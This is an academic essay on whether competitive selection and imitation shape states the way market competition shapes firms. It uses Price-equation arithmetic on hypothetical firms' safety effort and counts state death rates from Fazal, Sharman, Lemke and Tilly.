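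The pace of change matters because a lesson is useful only while conditions resemble those that produced it. Massed infantry attacks, which were possible in 1870 despite heavy casualties, failed against the machine guns and quick-firing artillery of 1914. In Haym and Motin's account, the Ottoman Empire relied on practices from its years of military success while its European rivals moved ahead. Technology can change just as quickly for firms, or faster in some industries. But a firm can usually learn from several rounds of results before its market changes, whereas an army may not fight at all before warfare changes.

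The causes of success are especially hard to identify in war. Prussia's victory in 1870 could have come from its staff, its conscripts and reserves, its railways, its artillery or the incompetence of the French command, and foreign observers had only one campaign from which to judge. A war ministry can't test explanations the way a retailer can, by rearranging ten shops and leaving ten others alone for comparison. Posen's early reading of the war in Ukraine is similarly ambiguous. He concluded that well-trained and well-armed defenders can inflict heavy losses on an attacker, but added that Ukraine would have done much worse against a better-prepared Russia. Firms also struggle to explain a rival's success when it depends on skills or habits that outsiders can't see.

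States should have a stronger incentive than firms to imitate successful rivals, since conquest is worse than bankruptcy. But the people who must change their ways often benefit from the old ones. Chinese officials lived partly on unofficial fees, so fiscal reform threatened their incomes even if it might have saved the dynasty. Managers' interests also diverge from those of their firms, but owners can tie managers' pay to profit or replace them, and states have no equivalent owners. A powerful or sheltered state may face little pressure at all, as Waltz said of Britain and the United States.

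Firms can also reform more easily than states. They can close a division, hire people with different skills or buy a company that has them, and if they fail to change, new competitors may enter the market. A state has to work with the population and most of the officials it has. *From Offsetting to Emulation* (Dall'Agnol 2022) recounts how Russia attempted military reforms in 1992, 1997 and 2003 without fundamentally changing its forces, before the reform that began in 2008 succeeded. Reform in Japan required the overthrow of the government and a civil war. Firms can still be slow, however. Haym and Motin mention that General Motors and Ford took many years to adapt to Toyota's methods, despite intense Japanese competition in the 1980s.

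States are therefore likely to learn slowly and to pick up useless practices along with useful ones. Competition can still shape them. By Alchian's standard, a slow learner suffers only if its actual rivals learn faster. China learned more slowly than Japan and, as a result, lost the war between them in 1895.

### Whether learning needs elimination

Realists who accept that states rarely die can still argue that governments learn from one another's misfortunes, so selection hardly needs to operate. Sharman objects that this argument still depends on selection, because theorists can expect organizations to learn the right lessons only if something eliminates those that learn the wrong ones. Without elimination, ineffective practices and mistaken beliefs can last indefinitely.

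This goes too far as a claim about whether learning can happen at all. People learn from burns that do not kill them, and Japan's rulers learned from China's defeat even though China survived it. Military failure also threatens rulers even when their states are safe. Napoleon III lost his throne during the war of 1870, and the shogunate fell after it proved unable to keep foreigners out. Policymakers can face a penalty for failure that is close to elimination, so they have good reason to pay attention to what works.

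Sharman's objection is stronger about the quality of what states learn. A shopkeeper's bad theory of retailing usually disappears when the shop eventually closes, but a state may keep a bad theory of war for decades, especially if it seldom fights, and states that admire it may even adopt the theory. The spread of a practice among states is therefore weak evidence that it works, since governments may have copied it for some other reason.

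### Copying to be accepted

In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell asked why organizations in the same field grow alike even when this does not make them more efficient. They attributed it to pressure from those an organization depends on, copying under uncertainty, and the shared training of professionals. Their account of copying resembles Alchian's, except that they expected organizations to follow others that seemed legitimate or successful whether or not the copied practice improved results. Officers who have attended similar academies and read the same journals may likewise come to favour the same kind of army.

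John Meyer and colleagues applied this reasoning to whole states in 1997. They imagined the discovery of an unknown society on an island, and predicted that it would soon have a government with many of the usual ministries, recognition by other states, and official statistics in the standard categories. The islanders would be following a model of what a proper state looks like more than responding to their own needs, and would often adopt it on paper without putting much of it into practice. Such a model could explain why even micro-states that no army could defend have the institutions of larger countries, which competition for military advantage could not explain.

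In 1996, Dana Eyre and Mark Suchman extended the argument to weapons, where one would expect military need to matter most. They suggested that governments in poorer countries buy advanced weapons partly because modern states are supposed to own them. A squadron of supersonic fighters may then be partly a symbol of statehood, like a flag or a national airline, even if the country lacks the pilots and mechanics to use it well.

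States also copied one another without military competition before modern times. In *State Formation through Emulation*, Chin-Hao Huang and David Kang argue that the early states of Korea, Japan and Vietnam formed by copying China, with little war. They define emulation as copying those one respects or admires, which makes success in competition secondary. Their cases seriously challenge the view that states converge only under threat. But China was by far the strongest state in the region and offered its neighbours protection in return for deference, so both admiration and self-interest gave them reason to copy it.

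### The drill manual and the spiked helmet

Two Prussian exports help separate copying for strength from copying for acceptance. The drill manual taught soldiers how to move and fire, so a better one might win battles, whereas the spiked leather helmet mainly made soldiers look Prussian. The United States gave spiked helmets to its mounted troops in 1872 and its infantry in 1881, and Britain introduced one in 1878, decades before either country created a general staff. Waltz's theory can explain why they went without a general staff, since both armies were outside the immediate arena of competition, but it gives no reason for them to adopt the helmet. A desire for legitimacy could explain that, and so could ordinary fashion.

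The distinction is not always clear. A ministry that can't tell which part of the Prussian system led to victory may sensibly copy all of it, including the cheap parts that probably did nothing. A smart uniform might also help recruiting or morale. And a government can translate the manual to impress foreign visitors and never use it.

Governments' behaviour after adopting a practice is therefore more revealing. We would expect a government that wants strength to spend money on things foreigners never see, such as reserve lists and railway timetables for mobilization, and to prefer keeping them secret. It should adapt the foreign model to local conditions, drop what fails in exercises, and look for a new model if the old one starts losing wars. It should also move fastest when a neighbour becomes more dangerous. A government that wants acceptance has more reason to spend on what visitors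 will notice, stay close to the original model, and keep it even if it performs badly. Its timing should depend more on recognition or membership of international bodies than on threats. The same test would suit AI developers that copy one another's safety frameworks.

Argentina's timing suggests that it imitated to become stronger, since it acted when Chile's lead became alarming. The evidence on Japan's motives is mixed. Its leaders adapted foreign institutions to Japanese conditions and accepted revolts over taxes and conscription, which suggests that they wanted more than the appearance of a modern state. But they kept modelling the army on France's in the early 1870s, after Prussia had defeated France, which is harder to explain as a search for strength. The legal reforms were meant to win Western acceptance. Haym and Motin report that the government wanted Western-style police and courts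 so that it could revise the unequal treaties, and that it made the constitution nominally democratic to impress Western powers. Acceptance also had practical value, because the treaties had left Japan little control over its tariffs. In 1887 the statesman Inoue Kaoru said that Japan must make its empire "like the countries of Europe". Many of his colleagues deeply mistrusted those countries and believed that Japan could join their system safely only with a powerful army.

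## What selection requires and what counts as success

Imitation spreads a practice by changing the actors that adopt it. Competitive selection can make a practice more common even if no actor changes, because actors that already follow it are more likely to survive or grow. Alchian's industry came to use less labour this way, even though no firm changed its workforce. Whether selection works similarly among great powers, or among companies that spend different amounts on safety, depends on four conditions.

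### Conditions for selection

Selection requires actors to differ in some trait. If every firm in an industry spent exactly a tenth of its budget on safety, competition could bankrupt half of them and the survivors would still spend a tenth. In *Population Thinking and Evolutionary Economic Analysis* (2004), Andersen therefore wants economists to study the whole spread of behaviour in an industry, including firms far from the norm, instead of a typical firm.

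The trait must also last, because a state that is aggressive one year and conciliatory the next gains no steady advantage from either. Genes provide this continuity in animals, and scholars who apply selection to organizations usually attribute it to routines and institutions. For states, Rendall suggests lasting material resources and strategic culture, by which he means a country's beliefs and preferences about international relations and the institutions that embody them.

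Competition can select only among traits that last, and some of Waltz's own reasoning makes this condition harder to meet. The English historian A. J. P. Taylor long expected Germany to make another bid for supremacy after the Second World War. When it made none, he concluded that the Germans had changed their national character. Waltz argued in 1986 that the main change was in Germany's position, since it was no longer a great power. But if conduct adapts so readily to position, it is not a lasting trait that competition could favour or penalize. The German case suggests that resources and institutions are better candidates for selection than foreign policies are, though it doesn't settle the matter, because defeat and occupation had also changed the country's institutions.

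For selection to act on a trait, the trait must affect survival or growth. If it doesn't, it may still spread or fade by chance, which biologists call drift. Bagg's *When will a Darwinian approach be useful for the study of society?* (2017) describes drift as the biologist's default explanation when there is no good evidence that a trait is useful. Chance matters more in small populations, and there are very few great powers. Location can also matter more than conduct. Germany overran Belgium and Norway in 1940 but not Switzerland or Sweden, and John Setear, whom Rendall quotes, doubts that Swiss and Swedish foreign policy had been so much better. If geography made the difference, Swiss and Swedish policies lasted without having helped those states survive.

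Finally, the test must recur often enough to have an effect before the environment changes. Andersen gives two reasons why the traits that competition rewards will change over time. First, competition favors those that exploit new opportunities quickly while a population is small compared with what its environment can support, and those that are finely adapted to the environment once it is crowded. Second, the environment includes other populations, which are also changing. An industry, for example, faces suppliers and rival industries that are themselves developing.

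This last condition weakens one defence of Waltz, that harsh competition in earlier centuries already removed the unfit states. Rendall notes that the defence works only if much the same traits helped states survive throughout those centuries. The defence also doesn't explain what would remove a state that later changed its behaviour.

### Separating selection from change within actors

None of these conditions requires any actor to disappear. An equation that the American geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s makes this clear, and it also separates selection from imitation. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives a version that applies to any population whose members have shares and a measurable trait. Let *s* be a firm's market share and *z* the value of its trait, and let a prime (′) mark the values at a later date. The average trait *Z*, weighted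 by market share, is the sum of *s* × *z* over all firms. Its change is then

*Z*′ − *Z* = Σ (*s*′ − *s*) *z* + Σ *s*′ (*z*′ − *z*)

where Σ means "add up over all firms". To derive this, write the change as Σ *s*′*z*′ − Σ *sz*, then subtract and add Σ *s*′*z* and regroup. The sum containing *s*′ − *s* is the selection term. It takes each firm's trait as it was at the start and counts only the shift in shares. The sum containing *z*′ − *z* covers everything that changed inside the firms, which Andersen says may include innovation, imitation, learning and the loss of knowledge.

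Three hypothetical firms, A, B and C, devote different proportions of their effort to safety. The table shows what happens to the average if only market shares change, if only firm A's safety effort changes, and if both change.

| | Market shares of A, B, C (%) | Safety effort of A, B, C (%) | Average effort (%) | Selection (points) | Change within firms (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40, 40, 20 | 20, 10, 5 | 13 | – | – |
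| Shares shift | 30, 45, 25 | 20, 10, 5 | 11.75 | −1.25 | 0 |
| A cuts its effort | 40, 40, 20 | 12, 10, 5 | 9.8 | 0 | −3.2 |
| Both | 30, 45, 25 | 12, 10, 5 | 9.35 | −1.25 | −2.4 |

If A loses ten points of market share, that lowers the average by 2 points (10% of 20). The gains of B and C add back 0.5 and 0.25, so the average falls by 1.25 points even though every firm is as careful as before. If A instead keeps its share but cuts its effort by 8 points, the average falls by 3.2 points (40% of 8) without any selection. If both happen, A's cut matters less because A has become smaller. No firm closes in any of these cases.

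The selection term also equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the strength of its link with growth. The variance, which measures how widely the firms differ, is 36 here. The link is a slope of about −0.035, meaning that growth in market share was about 3.5 percentage points lower for each extra point of safety effort. If either number were zero, there would be no selection, so the actors must differ and the trait must be linked to survival or growth. Selection can also use up the variety it depends on. After the shift in shares, the variance is about 33, so the same slope would now lower the average by only about 1.15 points. Andersen points out that new variety must come from changes within firms. Shifts in shares alone could never bring the average below 5%, the level of the least careful firm, but cuts within firms could bring it to zero.

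The equation is true by definition, and some scientists think this makes it useless. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice to score one more goal than your opponent. Frank replies that he had already called it a mathematical tautology, meaning that it expresses the same quantity in another form. Much of statistics does this, and a restatement is useful if it reveals hidden relations. He also accepts that the equation can't predict several rounds of change without further assumptions. *Simple unity among the fundamental equations of science* (2019) gives the equation no meaning beyond dividing the change into two parts.

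The equation therefore doesn't show why firm A lost customers. Its safety work may have delayed its products, or its products may simply have been worse. The arithmetic would be the same either way, so calling the result selection against safety requires evidence that safety effort caused the loss. Nor does a selection term of zero show that competition had no effect. Firm A may have cut its safety effort because it feared losing customers or saw a less careful rival growing. Competition would then have lowered the average by 3.2 points while the selection term stayed at zero. Finding out whether markets discourage caution requires examining both terms.

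### Survival, rank or influence

The calculation also depends on how much weight each actor gets. Biologists usually measure how common a trait is by counting the organisms that carry it. Rendall points out that size also matters in economics and international relations. There are more corner shops than Walmarts, but the giant firms define their markets. Similarly, more states resemble Romania than Russia, but Rendall holds that states like Russia together shape world politics more than all the others combined. Weighting actors by size or influence implies that success means more than survival.

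Realists often write as though success meant survival, but *Making sense of survival* argues that neorealists use different interpretations of survival as if they were the same. It proposes making the idea more precise by asking what governing elites stand to lose, especially the stability of their regime and the integrity of the state's territory. Germany in 1918 survived as a state but lost its monarchy and some of its land, so whether its war policy secured its survival depends on which of these one counts.

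Robert Keohane, an American political scientist who has written mainly on cooperation and international institutions, objected that selection could hardly work on states if so few of them died. Waltz replied that he did not see why. He argued that selection is faster and surer among many small firms, where the death rate is high. In an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers, more firms survive, but their "fortunes nevertheless rise and fall", and the market still rewards some and penalizes others. Great powers also come and go, though not often.

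The example of the three firms supports Waltz's logic, since the average changed without any firm failing. But he conceded in the same passage that selection works less well in oligopolies, so an analyst needs to know more about the particular firms and can predict less from the market alone. The great powers are an oligopoly, so by Waltz's own account selection among them should be fairly weak.

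According to Rendall, this reply implicitly changes the definition of fitness from a propensity to survive to a propensity to reach the top and stay there. He accepts the change but thinks Waltz missed its consequences. Survival is easy enough that Norway, Niger and North Korea all manage it with very different policies. Remaining a great power is much harder, and there is no reason to suppose the same traits help with both.

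Rendall therefore defines a state's fitness as its expected influence over international relations. He prefers influence to power because a state may have power it doesn't use, as the United States did between the world wars, and may have effects it never intended. His measure also includes the influence a state has through its imitators. Nationalism helped Napoleonic France conquer half of Europe, but Germany copied it, unified, and then eclipsed France, so French nationalism both increased and decreased France's influence. In the Price equation above, Germany's copying would count as change within an actor, whereas Rendall treats it as a kind of reproduction. Either treatment is legitimate if the analyst uses it consistently.

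Rendall's main example contrasts Sweden with Prussia. After the seventeenth century, Sweden dropped out of great-power competition and enjoyed three centuries of relative calm. Prussia rose to become the core of Germany, but it fought repeatedly and ended up partitioned after two failed bids to dominate Europe. Sweden is the better model for a state that wants security, and Prussia for one that wants influence. During the Moroccan crisis of 1911, the younger Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the German General Staff, complained that if Germany backed down it could only "make money without interference and develop into ninnies". Rendall argues that such attitudes helped Prussia to rise, and that we should expect to find them in great powers because states without them seldom become one. Leaders who hold them may sincerely believe that they are defending themselves or serving God, rather than wanting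 influence as such.

Mearsheimer argues that survival must be every state's primary goal, because a state that doesn't survive can pursue no other. Rendall replies that a firm which puts avoiding bankruptcy first may give up its chance to grow. Survival is necessary for success, but the most successful states or firms aren't necessarily those that took the most care to survive.

His evidence suggests that great powers tend to be expansionist, but it doesn't show that expansion increases a state's expected influence. He compares great-power politics to a casino, where nobody plays at the top table without staking heavily. The people at that table may all be gamblers even though gambling loses money on average. Similarly, great powers may tend to be expansionist because expansion is a risky policy with a few spectacular winners, even if it lowers the expected influence of the states that try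 it. Sweden itself had been an expansionist power. Its king, Charles XII, invaded Russia in 1707, and his army's destruction at Poltava two years later led to the loss of most of Sweden's Baltic empire. To show that expansion pays off on average, one would have to count the states that tried it and failed along with those that reached the top.

The result also depends on when one measures it. Rendall suggests that extreme nationalism increased German and Japanese influence in the 1930s by helping both states mobilize their resources, then reduced it by provoking the coalitions that defeated them. An observer would have judged the trait a success in 1940 and a failure in 1945. Waltz's expectation that other states will combine against a bid for domination fits the longer period better. But influence gained in the short run can still greatly affect international politics, as it did in those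 years.

### Propensities and results

If fitness means influence, saying that the fittest states have the most influence looks circular. Rendall answers that fitness is a propensity, not a result. A lion may catch a fast gazelle and miss a slow one, but that doesn't show the slow one was fitter. Likewise, a firm that profits by luck or a state that is influential once by luck has not shown that it is fit. Fitter actors should do better on average over many occasions, and this prediction is not circular because it could fail.

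Another objection is that influence exists only in particular relationships, so no state can be fitter than others overall. Rendall replies with the example of three baseball teams, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. One of them may still have the best chance of winning the most games over a season.

These answers remove the logical circle, but an analyst still has to estimate a propensity without inferring it from the result alone. Biologists can time gazelles and watch many hunts, but the history of the great powers has happened only once. Someone who says that militarism made Prussia fit, and cites Prussia's rise as proof, is arguing in a circle again. The claim needs a reason, independent of the outcome, why militarism should help, and then a check on other militaristic states. Rendall gives examples of such reasoning, including the expectation that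 a successful firm will often give up some profit if doing so hurts its rivals more.

Bagg explains why it is harder to identify the advantage a trait confers in societies than in animals. Biologists have made progress because they already know some of what matters for fitness, such as finding food, avoiding predators and attracting good mates. Many more pressures affect social practices, researchers can seldom test them by experiment, and a plausible selection explanation often repeats what historians already knew. Bagg treats the market as an unusually well-understood pressure. This makes selection easier to study in firms than in states, because firms need revenue and researchers can often measure it. But we can't infer from this how a particular trait, such as effort spent on safety, will affect revenue.

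### Selection inside states and firms

Selection can also take place inside the actors. In the mid-twentieth century, many naturalists explained self-sacrifice in animals by its benefit to the group. Critics in the 1960s replied that a selfish member of a self-sacrificing group would leave more offspring than its companions, so selfishness should spread within the group even if it harmed the group. Biologists who developed multilevel selection theory responded by studying selection both among groups and among the individuals within them, either of which may be stronger in a given case.

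Firms face the same tension. A firm does better if its employees work long hours for low pay, share what they know and never leave for a rival, but employees who do this may do worse than more selfish colleagues. The Price equation can represent both levels because, as Andersen and Frank show, it can be applied again to the changes inside each actor. Suppose that firm A has two equally large divisions, one devoting 30% of its effort to safety and the other 10%, which gives the firm its original 20%. If the less careful division grows until it makes up nine-tenths of the firm, A's average falls to 12%, even though neither division has changed its practices. To an outsider, the firm would appear to have cut its safety effort, but an insider would see that the less careful division had gained a larger share of the firm's resources.

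Rendall argues that Waltz overlooked this tension in the case of states. Waltz scorned theories that expect states to risk their survival for international peace, but he seems to have expected leaders to risk their own political survival for national security. In a debate about the spread of nuclear weapons, he dismissed the worry that domestic pressure would make new nuclear states act recklessly, saying that rulers like Saddam Hussein were hardy survivors who would not commit suicide. Rendall replies that if a ruler needs a risky policy to keep support at home, the rulers who survive will be those who adopt it.

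The two contests conflicted over nationalism at first and later aligned. The French revolutionary wars showed that nationalism made states stronger, but it also threatened dynasties, whose claim to rule did not come from the nation. Europe's monarchs were wary of it, so they removed or sidelined those who tried to use it. By the late nineteenth century, governments had learned to use national feeling to their advantage. Nationalism then helped both politicians at home and their states abroad, and Rendall links this combination to the intense rivalry that ended in two world wars.

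Rendall thinks the spread of democracy has separated the two again. Citizens fund wars and die in them, and most people value what they have more than what they might gain. Elections therefore tend to favour cautious politicians, even though competition among great powers favours ambitious states. This also helps him with a difficulty in his theory. If great powers behaved as though they wanted influence above all, they should often join a strong aggressor to share the spoils, but they more often oppose it. He argues that leaders resist aggressors because this gives their supporters the security they want.

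It is harder to explain why cautious democracies have not lost out to more ambitious dictatorships. Rendall compares them to firms owned and managed by their workers, which appear to give more weight to keeping jobs, and perhaps to safety at work, than to maximizing profit. Such firms are rare, apparently because people seldom start them rather than because they fail more often or produce less. Workers who share in the earnings have reason to work well, so the firm can spend less on supervision. Rendall thinks Western democracies had a similar advantage during the Cold War, since the Soviet Union competed harder but had fewer resources. A trait that is a disadvantage in competition can therefore persist if it also brings a compensating advantage, and a firm that spends heavily on safety would need one too.

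Nuclear weapons could also explain the caution that Rendall attributes to democracy, because they may have made war among the great powers too dangerous. Rendall replies that nuclear weapons cannot explain why the democracies of Western and Central Europe did not return to the intense rivalry that Mearsheimer had predicted after the Cold War. But most of these countries remained allied with the United States, which gave them less reason to fear one another, so their record does not show how much democracy contributed.

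Multilevel selection nevertheless creates a serious problem for Waltz, who wanted to explain international outcomes without a theory of what happens inside states. If domestic contests decide which leaders hold office, pressure from other states may favour one kind of conduct while the politicians who survive at home practise another. By 1986 Waltz accepted that his theory sometimes needed a theory of domestic politics, but he advised scholars to keep the two separate until someone could unite them. Rendall believes he has united them. He has at least provided a common framework, but it can fit almost any outcome unless the analyst says beforehand which contest will prevail.

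Research on firms that Rendall quotes suggests that where selection among firms is frequent and severe, successful firms should have committed employees whose interests match the firm's, with more conflict of interest and inefficiency where selection is rare and weak. Leaders lose office far more often than states lose their independence, so this reasoning suggests that success at home usually does more than success abroad to determine how states behave. Waltz could answer that failure abroad also removes leaders, as it removed Napoleon III. Success at home then depends partly on success abroad, but only when failure abroad becomes visible while the people responsible are still in office.

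## How often states are eliminated, and which ones

Waltz conceded in 1979 that the death rate among states is "remarkably low", whereas many firms die. He asked which would still be around in a hundred years: the United States, the Soviet Union, France, Egypt, Thailand and Uganda, or Ford, IBM, Shell, Unilever and the tractor maker Massey-Ferguson. He would bet on the states, perhaps even on Uganda. Almost halfway through those hundred years, each list has lost one name. The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and an American company bought Massey-Ferguson's tractor business in 1994.

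Eleven names are too few to settle the matter, and the result depends on whether today's Russia counts as the same state as the Soviet Union. The list of states that most political scientists use treats them as the same, which puts Waltz ahead. Published death rates also differ because scholars disagree about what counts as a state and what counts as a death.

### Counting dead states

The political scientist Tanisha Fazal made the first systematic count of state deaths. Fazal (2022), in *The Return of Conquest?*, defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. This includes annexation and some occupations. She counts Iraq and Afghanistan after the American invasions, for example, although the United States did not change their borders. Her full list also includes states that merged by agreement or broke up. It covers only countries that had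 a minimum population and some diplomatic recognition.

Fazal's *State Death* reports that about half the countries on the map in 1816 no longer exist. It also counts 66 deaths among the 207 states that existed at any time between 1816 and 2000, or just under a third. Fifty of the 66 deaths were violent, so about a quarter of all states died by force. The states of 1816 had a higher death rate than the rest because they existed throughout the whole dangerous period, and because many small German and Italian states were absorbed into unified countries. Most of the other states on Fazal's list were formed after conquest had become rare.

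Between 1816 and 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average. There were roughly 65 states then, about a third as many as now, so about 0.5% of states died each year. Violent state death virtually ceased after 1945, according to Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*.

Many of these deaths were also temporary. Austria, Prussia and Russia divided what was left of Poland in 1795, and it returned as a state in 1918. Fazal writes in a 2022 essay that about half of the states that died violently later revived. Sharman, the critic of Waltz discussed earlier, counts 15 of 50.

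### The half-life of a state

Sharman estimates that about 0.1% of states a year disappeared by force and did not come back. This is a fifth of Fazal's rate for 1816–1945, but the two figures are compatible. Fazal's count also gives a rate between 0.1% and 0.2% if it excludes states that were later revived and is averaged over the whole period since 1816, including the decades after 1945, when there were many more states and hardly any deaths.

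An annual rate this small is easier to grasp as a half-life, the time it takes for half of a group to disappear. If a fraction *r* disappears each year, the half-life is the number of years *t* for which (1 − *r*)^*t* = ½. At 0.1% a year, half of all states would be gone in about 690 years. Sharman puts the rate for firms at about 10% a year, which gives a half-life of under 7 years. Including temporary conquests would raise the rate for states to 0.14% if 15 of 50 victims revived, or 0.2% if half did. The half-life for states would then be between 350 and 490 years.

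Wendt concluded that natural selection, by which he meant the elimination of unfit states, can explain little about how modern states behave. It works only when survival is difficult, and for most modern states it is not. He thought imitation and learning could change a population of states much faster, because neither requires states to be eliminated first.

Some arithmetic supports him. Suppose that half of 200 states are reckless, that only reckless states die, and that no state changes its behavior or enters the system. With a death rate of 0.1% a year, the reckless share would drop from 50% to about 45% in a century. At the 10% rate for firms, the reckless half would be gone within seven years. Real selection is never this accurate, so the effect on states would be even weaker.

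### Buffer states and the weak link with power

The low rate would matter less if the few states that died were reliably weak or badly run, since other governments could learn from their deaths. Fazal tested this with event history analysis, which estimates how a state's risk of death in a given year depends on its circumstances at the time. She found only a tenuous link between power and survival. The clearest danger was being a buffer state, one lying between two rivals.

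Fazal argues that buffer states are vulnerable because the rivals around them cannot credibly promise not to seize them. Two rivals might both be content to leave the country between them independent, but each fears that the other will take it and gain resources and a better position for attack. Each therefore has a reason to move first. Poland lay between three ambitious monarchies, and Paraguay between Argentina and Brazil, which defeated it in 1870. Korea lay among China, Russia and Japan, and Japan annexed it in 1910. A buffer can survive if its neighbours lack the means to take it or if somebody else restrains them, though Fazal thinks such cases are rare.

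*Political Geography and the Survival of States* (Lemke, 2025) finds strong support for the danger of being a buffer and none for territorial disputes as the underlying cause. Such disputes could have explained the pattern, because neighbours that dispute territory are more likely both to become rivals and to seize the disputed land. *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) had followed up Fazal's finding by examining territorial as well as geographic routes to state death, and Lemke later tested the objection on a much larger set of cases. Lemke's chapter also finds that buffers are more likely to lose their wars, which is part of the reason they die.

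These results do not contradict Waltz directly, because he expected competition to punish foolish conduct, and a weak state may be prudent. Conduct can also affect survival by means other than power, as when a small state finds a good protector. Powerful states also run risks that weak ones avoid, as Germany and Japan did before foreign armies occupied them in 1945. Still, the main reward Waltz promised for sensible policy was a better position relative to other states. If a better position does little to keep a state alive, elimination does little to spread sensible policy. The clearest cause of state death is location, which governments cannot change or copy from rivals.

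### Recognized and unrecognized polities

All these counts exclude political units that others never accepted as states. The sociologist David Strang included them in a 1991 study that followed polities outside Europe from 1415 onwards. He found that polities Western powers recognized as sovereign seldom became colonies, while unrecognized ones very often did.

Fazal describes a similar pattern in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when African and Asian countries that had only commercial treaties with Britain or France were more likely to die than countries in Latin America and the Middle East that hosted those powers' embassies and consulates. Britain signed treaties with Sindh, Nagpur and Punjab, and many Indian leaders took the treaties as recognition. But Britain never established diplomatic missions there, and it annexed all three in the 1840s and 1850s. An embassy might not have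 saved them, because Britain may have withheld full recognition from places it already dominated or hoped to take.

Lemke has since widened the definition of a state to include "territorial contenders", organizations that govern people and exclusively control territory but lack general diplomatic recognition, such as Somaliland or the self-declared caliphate of ISIS. In *Territorial Contenders*, Lemke and Crabtree (2019) identified 187 contenders inside 62 sovereign states. Their statement that contenders outnumber sovereign states by three to one is true only of those 62 countries.

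International politics can be dangerous for contenders, which govern without international recognition. The 187 contenders account for 1,942 yearly observations, so each appears in the data for only about ten years on average. If all of them had been eliminated within the period, their death rate would be nearly 10% a year, about the same as Sharman's figure for firms. The true rate is somewhat lower, because some contenders outlasted the data and others may have stopped being contenders by winning recognition. The average contender governed 1.5 million people and had about 9,000 troops, more than many sovereign states have.

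Recognition is probably not the only reason for the difference. A contender by definition holds land that an existing government claims, so it starts with a determined enemy. About 80% of contenders experience armed conflict, and many end when the state they broke away from defeats them. But contenders closely resemble the units in Waltz's theory, which are armed, cannot count on anyone's protection, and often perish. Competitive selection seems to work quickly among contenders and very slowly among recognized states, even though both exist under anarchy.

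Even here, the strong do not seem to have an advantage. *How States Die* (Lemke 2025), which combines sovereign states and contenders, finds that neither strength nor victory in war is associated with longer survival. In a review of the book, the political scientist Kristian Skrede Gleditsch notes that defeat does increase the risk of death. Both findings can hold if losing a war endangers a state but winning one leaves it no safer than staying at peace. That would reward caution more than the ambition that Rendall attributes to great powers. Gleditsch thinks the book's findings fit the English school, which studies the rules and institutions that states share, better than they fit realism.

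Gleditsch also questions Lemke's definition. Lemke counts some cases in which a contender overthrows the government and takes its place, and Gleditsch asks why other changes of regime should not count too. Lemke treats Somalia as having died in 1991, when its government collapsed, although it kept its seat at the United Nations and its borders on the map. His definition is reasonable for studying whether governing institutions last, but it covers civil war and collapse as well as conquest, so we learn less from his rates than from Fazal's about what states do to one another.

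### Countries no army could defend

Sharman did fieldwork in three micro-states, St Kitts and Nevis, Seychelles and Nauru, and found that their governments hardly worried about conquest, even though such states ought to be the easiest to conquer. Nauru has about 12,000 people on 21 square kilometres and no armed forces. St Kitts and Nevis came close to losing territory through a referendum in 1998, when 62% of voters on Nevis chose to secede, just short of the required two-thirds. In 1981, a band of mercenaries tried to replace the rulers of Seychelles but did not seek to abolish the state.

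Nauru fits the comparison with firms especially poorly. Phosphate mining once made it one of the world's richest countries per head. Then the phosphate ran low, the government squandered the trust fund meant to replace the mining income, and in 2004 creditors took over the country's property in Australia. A mining company in that position would have closed, but Nauru carried on, partly by selling things that only a sovereign state can sell. It has hosted asylum seekers for Australia and switched its diplomatic recognition between Beijing and Taipei three times since 2002.

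Some micro-states have had valuable assets. Nauru's phosphate was once worth a great deal, and tax havens and ocean fisheries are valuable today, so a lack of outside interest doesn't fully explain why micro-states survive. Some do have powerful friends, but explaining their survival this way concedes most of Sharman's argument, because a state that can rely on others for its security is not living by self-help. Micro-states are also too numerous to set aside if the question is how anarchy shapes states, and not just great powers.

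### Was selection harsher in the past?

Some figures support the defence that the hard selection happened long ago. The sociologist Charles Tilly estimated in 1975 that Europe had about 500 more or less independent political units in 1500 and about 25 in 1900. That is a net decline of 0.75% a year, more than seven times Sharman's rate for modern states. Even slow attrition adds up over longer periods. Wendt himself cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. He accepts that selection may help explain how self-interested states came to dominate.

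Tilly's figures give the number of units at the two dates, but not the reasons the others disappeared. Many European principalities ended through marriage, inheritance or purchase, none of which depends on military skill. The political scientist Scott Abramson assembled yearly data on European states from 1100 to 1790. In results published in 2017, he found that small states continued to flourish well into the period when large armies were supposed to have eliminated them, especially where trade and towns were growing. On this evidence, much of the consolidation came after 1790, when Napoleon and the German princes divided up the small territories of the Holy Roman Empire and nationalists later unified Germany and Italy.

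Other data fit Tilly's account better. Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues found that in Europe between 1490 and 1790, states that had grown through war were likely to grow further (cited in Schultz 2025, *Holding the World Together?*). The two findings may both be right, since many small states could have survived while the winners of wars grew much larger than the rest. If so, early modern competition enlarged the leading states more than it eliminated the others.

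The trend then reversed. David Lake and Angela O'Mahony showed in 2004 that the average territory of a state grew in the nineteenth century and shrank in the twentieth. Empires broke up, and most of the countries that replaced them were small. New states did not have to prove themselves in war before joining the international system, so about two-thirds of today's states were never tested, as independent countries, for whatever traits earlier centuries had selected for.

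### Rank, adaptation and threats that nobody carries out

If one counts losses of rank, as Waltz's reply to Keohane suggests, the record shows much more turnover. Waltz's 1979 book lists seven great powers in 1700, of which the Ottoman Empire, Sweden, the Netherlands and Spain had dropped off by 1800. The list has eight powers in 1910 and only two in 1945.

The table puts the rates on one scale. All but Sharman's two are rough calculations from the published counts.

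| Group and event | Basis | Rate per year | Years until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, permanent conquest | Sharman | 0.1% | 690 |
| States, any violent death, 1816–1945 | Fazal | 0.5% | 135 |
| European polities, net decline, 1500–1900 | Tilly | 0.75% | 90 |
| Great powers, loss of rank, 1910–1945 | Waltz | 4% | 18 |
| Unrecognized territorial contenders, end of control | Lemke and Crabtree | below 10% | at least 7 |
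| Firms, closure or takeover | Sharman | 10% | under 7 |

Between 1910 and 1945, a great power was about forty times as likely to lose that status in a given year as a modern state is to disappear permanently. That is serious competitive pressure, but the estimate is based on six losses, most of them in two world wars, and applies to a handful of countries. It also overstates the normal rate, because the period was chosen for its upheavals. For the century after 1700, the same calculation gives a little under 1% a year.

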